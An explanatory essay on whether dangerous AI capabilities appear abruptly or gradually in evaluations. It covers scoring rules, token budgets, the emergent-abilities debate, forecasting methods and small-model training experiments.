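# Whether dangerous AI capabilities appear abruptly or gradually in evaluations

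## What "abrupt" and "gradual" mean in a capability test

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attacking a computer network or copying itself onto other machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the leading models since November 2023, and scores have risen in every area it covers. Some researchers think models gain abilities in sudden, unpredictable jumps, while others think the underlying abilities grow steadily and most reported jumps come from how people score the tests.

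If hacking skill, for example, improves a little with each model, evaluators can watch it approach a worrying level, and defenders can fix software and tighten rules before it gets there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or expect a capability and when malicious people can use it. A sudden jump in capability can eliminate that buffer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that testing is also slow, and that researchers needed almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 to prepare and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological weapons.

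### How a test produces a number

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The frontier models discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). These models only produce text, so to make one act, engineers put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A model working through a task this way is called an agent.

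Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. The attempt ends when the budget runs out. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI has used a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which it describes as relatively low. The cap lowers scores but keeps them comparable across models. Improving the scaffold can also raise scores without any change to the model. After AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

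Models do not behave identically every time, so a single attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task, calculates its success rate on each, and averages those rates to get the model's score. In an invented test with four tasks, a model that succeeds in ten, three, one and none of its ten attempts has rates of 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and a score of 0.35. AISI also reports a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Here it is about 0.23, so another model's score of 0.5 would not be good evidence that it is more capable. With a hundred tasks and the same spread of rates, the standard error would be below 0.05.

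A model can also score zero on a task it sometimes completes. If it succeeds once in fifty tries on average, it has an 82% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. If its successor succeeds once in five, the score will probably rise from zero, even though the earlier model could already do the task occasionally.

Some evaluators report a model's average success rate over single attempts, while others count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a compilation of public hacking results by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes both AISI's average over single attempts and an OpenAI measure that gives the model 16 tries. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. Comparing a figure of one kind with a figure of the other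 can therefore make capability appear to jump even when it hasn't changed.

### Abrupt along which axis?

"Abrupt" describes a curve, and a curve needs a horizontal axis. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, makes this explicit with a definition. In slightly simplified notation, the measured ability is

A(s) = the average of m(Mₛ, x, y) over the tasks in D

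where Mₛ is the model at position s on the axis, x is a task and y its correct answer, D is the collection of tasks, and m is the scoring rule. Change the axis, the tasks or the rule and the same models can trace a different shape. For a claim about dangerous capabilities, four choices of axis matter.

**Model size.** Researchers take a family of similar models in several sizes and plot the score against the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the original emergence claim on this axis, that some abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The axis is logarithmic and often has few data points. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and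 Koyejo) re-examined the GPT-3 family using the four models available to query, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last two differ in size by a factor of 26, so a steep line between their scores could reflect either an abrupt jump or a gradual rise.

**Training steps.** The researcher tests one model at intervals during its training. The best-known abrupt change on this axis is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets the new ones right. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports another abrupt change, in language models, and likens it to grokking because both happen during training.

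Almost every graph of dangerous capabilities plots scores against **release date**. Each point is a newly released model, usually from one of several competing companies, and size, data, training methods and sometimes the scaffold all change between points. AISI draws a line through the best score so far. The line stays flat until a model beats the record, then rises vertically, so it looks like a staircase even if the underlying progress is smooth. The spacing of the steps reflects company release schedules. Whether a step shows an abrupt change depends on its height relative to the earlier trend.

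An evaluator can keep the model the same and raise the number of tokens it may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a model's ability as a curve over this token budget rather than a single score. One of its tests is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must complete a long attack of many dependent steps. No model AISI tried could finish that range on less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no completions, and the same models would have seemed to acquire the skill suddenly once the cap was raised.

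The emergence debate developed around graphs that plot ability against model size or amount of training. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a review of about 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of abilities as data or model size increases. Evaluators who worry about hacking or self-replication plot their results by release date. Findings from one kind of graph don't carry over to the other. Suppose a family of models goes from 10% to 90% success on some task while training compute rises tenfold, which is a steep rise on the size axis. The release-date graph will also jump if a developer covers that whole range in one release. If the developer instead covers it in five releases over a couple of years, each with about 1.6 times the compute of the one before, the release-date graph will show a gradual climb. Conversely, a skill that grows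 smoothly with size will jump on the release-date graph if a company skips several sizes or doesn't release its intermediate models.

A good study measures progress by release date separately from progress by effort. AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. Separately, AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens and found gains of up to 59%. Release date and effort also interact. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the trend for models of the past year is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt than with a limit of 2.5 million. So even a claim that progress is gradual, at a given pace, holds only for a stated budget.

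Averaging over tasks can hide abrupt changes. Zhao describes a simple model in which a network learns separate skills, each all at once, starting with those needed most often in its training data. The total error is then roughly the summed frequency of the skills it has not yet learned. If there are many skills with widely differing frequencies, the total error falls smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly. A hacking suite that pools dozens of tasks could behave the same way, with an average score that is accurate and rises smoothly but gives a defender no warning of a sudden jump on the one task they care about.

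### Sharp and unforeseen

Schaeffer and colleagues split the emergence claim into sharpness, meaning that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said at what scale this would happen. People often conflate the two, perhaps because, as CSET points out, Wei and colleagues' one-line definition mentions neither, although their argument depends on both.

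How sharply something changes is separate from how predictable the change is. Water boils sharply, but at a known temperature. A city's rents can creep up for ten years without any forecaster expecting it. For defenders, the bad combination is a sharp rise that comes as a surprise. A sharp rise with a known date is probably easier, since they can prepare for it, and a slow rise that nobody predicted at least becomes visible once it is under way.

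Sharpness and unpredictability also call for different evidence. Anyone can judge sharpness from the finished curve if it has enough points. Judging unpredictability requires comparing the curve with a forecast made before the results were known. Fitting a smooth line to existing results does not show that anyone could have drawn it beforehand. CSET raises this objection to the smoother scoring rules proposed by Schaeffer and colleagues, who devised them after others had found the jumps.

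### Level jumps, slope changes and months ahead of trend

On a graph of test results by release date, "abrupt" can mean either a level jump or a slope change. In a level jump, one model scores well above the trend line through its predecessors. In a slope change, progress speeds up and stays faster, with no single model standing out.

Suppose the best score on a test has been rising by two points a month and stands at 40 in January. No new model appears until July, when one scores 64. At the old rate, the best score in July would have been 52. The new model is 12 points above that, which puts it six months ahead of the trend.

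| Invented scores | January | July | Next January | Months ahead in July | Months ahead next January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 40 | 52 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Level jump in July, then the old pace | 40 | 64 | 76 | 6 | 6 |
| Pace doubles after January | 40 | 64 | 88 | 6 | 12 |

In July nobody can tell a level jump from a slope change. The difference shows only in later models, because the lead stays at six months after a jump but keeps growing after a slope change. Anyone interpreting a startling model in the week of its release therefore can't yet tell which has occurred.

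For measures that grow by doubling, a model's lead over the trend can be converted into time by multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. If the trend doubles every four months and a model's horizon is four times what the trend predicts, the model is two doublings, or eight months, ahead.

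The method for measuring abruptness comes from the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. It covered 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. Book production in Western Europe changed slope, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. It also jumped in level twice after the press, so the same trend can show both kinds of change.

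For AI, the unit shrinks to months. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability (90% interval: three to 13 months), and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, and Mythos Preview's lead could be modest or more than a year.

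Any such figure depends on the trend the analyst fits to the earlier points. AI Impacts studied the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. When it assumed linear or exponential growth, it found eleven jumps of more than ten years in one measure of size and six in another. It found none in the same data when it assumed hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

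The measure also fails when every earlier model scored zero, because the past rate of progress is then zero and the first success counts as infinitely far ahead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such cases for that reason, citing a scooter brand whose worldwide number went from zero to one on its first day of production. Dangerous capability tests often have this problem, because a test that scores only whether a model completed a whole attack will record zeros for years. Counting the steps completed gives the evaluator a rate to extrapolate.

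## Re-scoring old benchmarks: are the jumps made by the metric?

Wei and colleagues based their 2022 claim almost entirely on results that other teams had already published. In practice, they counted an ability as emergent if small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Many of their examples came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests for language models. They sorted 210 of its tasks by hand and listed 67 as emergent.

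One test was arithmetic, which involved adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the improvement coming at 68 billion. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering whose makers chose questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, DeepMind's Gopher models performed at chance until the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above chance.

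Their example of Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell the meanings of a word apart, shows how misleading a flat line can be. GPT-3 stayed at chance even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM with the same general design, and the 540-billion-parameter version, which used about eight times GPT-3's training compute, beat chance.

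Abilities also don't appear at a fixed model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

### Gradual gains under an all-or-nothing score

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues offered another explanation: the models had been improving steadily all along, and the scoring rules gave them no credit for it. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the well-tested finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. For a model with N parameters they write

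L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Turning the loss back into a probability gives the chance p that the model gets one token right:

p = e^(−L(N))

Now suppose the correct answer is T tokens long and an answer counts only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the model scores about p^T. If the score is instead the number of wrong tokens, it averages about T(1 − p).

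The table shows this calculation for a ten-token answer. The model sizes are invented, and loss is assumed to be inversely proportional to the square root of model size (α = −0.5).

| Relative model size | Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all ten are right (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 43 | 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
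| 520 | 0.97 | 74% | 0.3 |

The first fourfold increase in size removes two of the five errors but barely raises the exact score above zero. A developer who trained only the first and third models would see the score jump from about zero to 35%.

Under this formula, longer answers delay the rise on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. Making the answer ten times longer lowers the exact score as much as making the loss on each token ten times larger, and under the square-root assumption, a model must be 100 times bigger to make up for that. Compounding therefore explains the long flat stretch better than it explains a vertical step. To explain the step, Schaeffer and colleagues add that test sets were too small to register rare successes and that there were too few large models to fill in the curve. They also concede that p^T is only an approximation, because mistakes on different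 tokens are not independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the metric creates the jumps by scoring the same GPT-3 answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems in two ways. With exact scoring, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the answer was four or five digits long. With token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer, they improved steadily. Performance fell as answers got longer under both metrics, roughly as the paper's formulas predict, geometrically for exact scoring and linearly for edit distance. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, explains that exact scoring treats an answer that is off by one digit as no better than one that is off by a billion digits.

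Schaeffer and colleagues could not obtain outputs from most other model families, so they surveyed published BIG-Bench scores. For every combination of task, scoring rule and model family, they divided the range between the best and worst scores by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. A high value suggests a jump. At most five of the suite's 39 preferred scoring rules produced any jumps. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the model rates the correct option highest and no marks otherwise.

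That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules, most jumps will appear under them whether or not the rules cause the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a better test on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. They took multiple-choice tasks on which it appeared to jump and re-scored them with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model put on the correct answer. Under this score, the jumps disappeared. They also warned that some results will look like jumps by chance, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations to search.

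Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, in a range of sizes. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. The same happened with networks that classify handwritten characters when a network had to get several images in a row right to earn any credit. These experiments show that a harsh scoring rule is enough to create a jump. The evidence on whether harsh rules created the jumps in language models is the re-scored arithmetic and LaMDA results.

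### What a score of zero rules out

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail n independent attempts in a row with probability 0.999^n. That probability falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so an evaluator needs roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

A short run of failures doesn't show that a model's true success rate is near zero. A model with a true success rate of 26% still fails ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so zero successes in ten attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate up to about 26%.

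A larger test suite narrows the range for a model's average success rate, but not for its success rate on any one task. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, its average success rate is probably below 0.3%, but its rate on any one of those tasks could still be as high as 26%.

When Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model they could query performed above chance under exact scoring. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured much lower success rates. It let a model try each problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to 100,000 attempts, and estimated the success rate by dividing successes by attempts. Small models that would have scored zero on a normal test succeeded about once in 100,000 tries, and the rate rose steadily with model size.

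They then trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, and used this method to predict the largest model's results from those of the smaller ones. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. That was the best of four forecasts. For a second series of models the HumanEval forecast was about 3% too high, and for Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task of naming films from emoji, it was 19% too high. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in size, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Still, Emoji Movie, which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, followed a smooth curve when the models were given enough attempts.

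Other tasks fit the p^T formula less well. Hu and colleagues plotted log(−log(success rate)) against the logarithm of model size, which gives a straight line if success follows the formula. On five of eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, the line bent toward accelerating improvement. On the other three, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, so the shape was unclear. Wei and colleagues had classified this group of tasks as improving smoothly, so sorting curves by eye had produced errors in both directions.

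Compounding errors can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step of a task follows a scaling law at its own rate, chaining the steps makes improvement slow down, because the hardest step comes to dominate. They suggest instead that a model contains several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A curve that assumes two mechanisms fitted their data better, but it has more adjustable numbers, and they call their own check superficial. Even the accelerating curves rose smoothly, but a forecaster who extended a line through the small models' results would have underestimated the large ones.

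### When only complete success counts

The main reply is Wei's 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei accepts that some jumps smooth out under a softer score but argues that they can still matter. If someone asks a chatbot for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. CSET agrees that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. The same argument applies to dangerous capabilities, since an attack that fails at its last step may do little damage.

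This reply supports the view that the jump matters, but it does not show that anything changed suddenly inside the model, which is the only claim Schaeffer and colleagues disputed.

Wei's 2022 paper also has some direct evidence. It warned that exact scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and it looked at the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss improved at model sizes where the ordinary score was flat, which supports the critics. But on the three tasks where the model writes its own answer, the loss also started to fall faster at about the size where the score began to rise sharply. This change was largest in a task about converting words from the phonetic alphabet, and switching to a smoother score does not remove it.

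Wei and colleagues also re-scored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in an answer with those in a reference text, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that these measures can themselves produce sharp jumps. BLEU multiplies the proportions of matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer.

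Wei also defends the graphs, noting that GPT-3's arithmetic performance still jumps between 7 and 13 billion parameters when model size is plotted on a linear axis. Wei grants that testing more model sizes might fill in the gap, but argues that the flat part of the curve still wouldn't help predict when the rise begins. On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before rising sharply, and Wei doubts that any other metric would smooth those curves.

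The critics have the stronger argument about sharpness for the best-known examples. A jump in an exact-match or multiple-choice score is no longer good evidence of a sudden change in the model. Anyone claiming such a change needs to show that the loss or another gradual measure also jumps, with enough attempts and model sizes to rule out simpler explanations. The phonetic alphabet task may meet part of that standard. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who also report a tipping point in training loss that persists under continuous scores.

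Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their critique does not rule out emergent abilities in large language models, and that some may be genuinely abrupt. Others have described its findings more strongly. According to CSET, the US House Science Committee wrote that Wei and colleagues' paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Stanford HAI titled part of its account of the critique "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

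### Smooth scores that nobody can extrapolate

Wei's more damaging objection is about prediction. A smooth substitute score would matter a great deal if researchers could use it to forecast the score they care about, but in 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Wei and colleagues could not use the loss on a handful of small models to predict the model size at which the exact score would rise sharply.

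Multiple-choice tests show why this is hard. Here the answer is a single choice, so there is no chain of tokens in which errors can compound. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how researchers calculate such scores, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation has four stages:

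1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. Rescale it so that the probabilities of the listed options add up to one.
4. Mark the question correct if the right option has the highest probability.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between a model's result on a single question and its training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first stage. That share fell to about 40% after the third stage, and fell further once answers were marked simply right or wrong.

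Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option out of four a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. To forecast the score, a researcher has to know how the probability of each wrong option on each question will change as the model grows. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these changes, because each answer depends on whether any wrong option has a higher probability than the right one.

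Wei and colleagues had seen signs of the same thing in 2022. On their three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities for right and wrong options moved together at first as model size increased, then separated at the size where the score began to rise.

This result makes the earlier critique less useful for forecasting. The Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps, but in the 2024 analysis it recovered almost none of the lost correlation with compute, because it too depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A score can rise without a visible jump and still be hard to predict for a larger model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but leave open whether those trends can be extrapolated accurately.

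### Re-analyses since 2025

Researchers still disagree about how common the problem is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when training conditions are tightly controlled. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the literature that choosing scores carefully reduces irregular behaviour but does not eliminate it.

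*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives the broadest count. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores rose predictably as training loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). Much of the unpredictability in the other 28 did not involve sudden jumps. Some of these tasks showed breakthroughs, but on others scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, were noisy or showed no trend.

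They also found that how performance on a task scales can depend on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's models showed a clean trend and another's showed an up-and-down curve. The two groups had used different architectures, question formats and numbers of answer options. The study's data come from just two projects, and the models in one of them had at most a billion parameters, so the 39% may not apply to frontier models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) adds that luck in training may matter, and that the odds of a successful outcome may shift gradually even where individual results look like breakthroughs.

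For one type of test, there is now a partial answer to Wei's challenge. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied two sets of maths problems on which a model writes out its own solution. They used Pythia, a family of eight openly available models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted this curve:

−log(pass rate) = E + K/C^α

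Here C is training compute, the pass rate is the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts, and E, K and α are numbers fitted to the data. The curve was tested by holding out the model trained with the most compute and predicting its result from the others. On grade-school problems, with one attempt or 100, the prediction of −log(pass rate) was off by about 10% if the other models included some with at least a hundredth of the held-out model's compute. Forecasts based only on smaller models were unreliable.

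A hundredfold range would cover many of the steps between published model sizes, including PaLM's step from 62 to 540 billion parameters. But these forecasts were retrospective and covered only one family of older models, all trained on the same data. Successive frontier models differ in much more than compute. Raising the number of attempts from one to 10,000 roughly tripled the curve's exponent α, so an evaluator can make progress look faster or slower by choosing how many attempts to allow.

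*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) tested more recent models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The questions are about Korean dates, ages and zodiac signs, and take up to seven steps to solve. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 operations scored near zero. Above that level, scores rose sharply, reaching 45% for o1. Son and colleagues then marked each step separately and fitted a straight line to the weaker models' scores. The line predicted the five strongest models' scores well on every step except the last.

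They attribute the jump to errors that accumulate over the steps, and expect that finer steps would show steady progress throughout. That is plausible, but accumulating errors should make the line fit gradually worse with each step, and the fit failed only at the end. The models also came from different companies, so the apparent compute threshold could partly reflect differences in training data.

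The p^T formula also works in reverse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fixes the chance of completing a whole task at 50% and asks how many steps it can have. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the answer is

H = log(0.5)/log(p)

H is about three steps at 80% accuracy per step, between six and seven at 90%, about 23 at 97%, and about 69 at 99%. Above roughly 80%, small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. The same applies to attacks made of many dependent steps. A developer who looks only at single-step accuracy could conclude that progress has nearly stopped while the length of task the model can complete is still doubling.

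Evaluators can use any of this as a warning only if they have the gradual measure before the jump occurs. One candidate for maths problems, from Schaeffer and colleagues' 2025 study, is the probability that a model gives to a correct solution written in advance. The relationship between this probability and the pass rate stayed stable even when it was fitted using models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall than those based on compute. The method requires a reference solution, and Hu and colleagues point out that when many different answers would succeed, the probability of one of them does not give the success rate. Hacking tasks often have several routes to success, so evaluators have to count completed steps or run many more attempts.

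## Training experiments: do real jumps occur inside models?

Successive products differ in too many ways for anyone to tell what caused a jump. Researchers who train models themselves can change one factor at a time. They can also save copies of a model (called checkpoints) as it learns, and repeat a run with only the random starting point changed. However, these experiments use models far smaller than frontier models, and they test skills such as addition or copying a sequence rather than hacking or self-replication.

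### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' scores on twelve tests against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses matched.

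On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and a set of grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) in both languages. On these four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. In a second experiment, 28 smaller models trained on at most 500 billion tokens never got clearly above chance on the same four tests, so their scores alone would not have shown that improvement was coming.

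Du and colleagues also re-scored the exam questions with gradual measures, as critics of the emergence claim recommend. The probability that a model gave to the right option stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier because the models became less confident in their wrong answers, without learning anything about the right ones. A model that ignores the question and gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than that before the threshold.

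So a harsh scoring rule does not create every flat stretch. Here, though, the curve bends after the flat stretch, and scores then climb gradually. The result is much stronger evidence that some abilities are hard to foresee than that they arrive at once. Other developers also can't use a loss of 2.2 as a warning sign, because the number depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

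The cause of the bend is unclear. Du and colleagues suggest that scores on harder tests start to rise later. Zhao and colleagues link the jump on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. That can't be the whole explanation, since GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, and scores on RACE, a reading test with much the same format as MMLU, improved from the start.

### Fine-tuning as an early signal

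A flat score gives a forecaster no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got an earlier signal by briefly training weak models on examples of the task. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.

The fine-tuned models showed the same flat stretch followed by a rise, but the rise began in weaker models. The more examples they trained on, the earlier it began. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with the formula

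E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples, E is the pre-training loss at which scores leave chance, and k, α and C are numbers fitted to the data. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter models and checked it against the larger ones. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests. They then removed the best small checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed. On MMLU, it worked with 4.3 times less training compute than the first model to beat chance. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Even the largest of these margins would have been too small to forecast across the eightfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to PaLM.

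Snell and colleagues also made one forecast about an ability that had not yet appeared. The LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

An evaluator could try the same method on a dangerous skill, but Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. In the second case, a score of zero understates what someone with access to the model's weights could get the model to do.

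### Luck between training runs

Scaling graphs usually show one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to do addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, the runs split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average changed much more smoothly. With only one run per size, the same experiment could show a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the random seeds.

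Suppose that the share of training runs that succeed rises evenly across five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size sees only whether that model succeeds or fails. At the middle size, two developers using the same recipe have a 50% chance of getting opposite results.

Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change that luck does not explain. One-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The two clusters also remained when the researchers replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer.

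Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers ran a more realistic test by partly resetting Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each mix of training data, they made 80 copies with random values in the last attention layer and the output layer, then retrained each copy on news text combined with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the smaller model split into runs that scored near zero and runs that scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. The larger model reached the guessing level every time. The loss on MMLU was also clustered, but the loss on the training text was not. The split was mainly between copies that gave a valid multiple-choice answer and copies that didn't, so it is weak evidence about whether chance determines deeper capabilities.

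Average accuracy can also jump. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models on artificial English sentences and varied the share that pointed to the correct rule for forming questions. At a share of 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%.

In these experiments, larger models succeeded more reliably, so luck matters most for skills that a model of a given size can only just learn. Those are also the skills that evaluators of dangerous capabilities most want to detect.

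### Sudden learning within a single run

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined when simple skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, appear during training. They used ten differently seeded versions of each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. The probability a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of the 143,000-step run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the rise took less than 1% of training. Because probability is a continuous measure, a harsh scoring rule cannot have caused the jump.

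Models learned the repetition task at different points in training depending on the seed, and larger models learned it sooner on average. All the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learned it, but some smaller ones never did.

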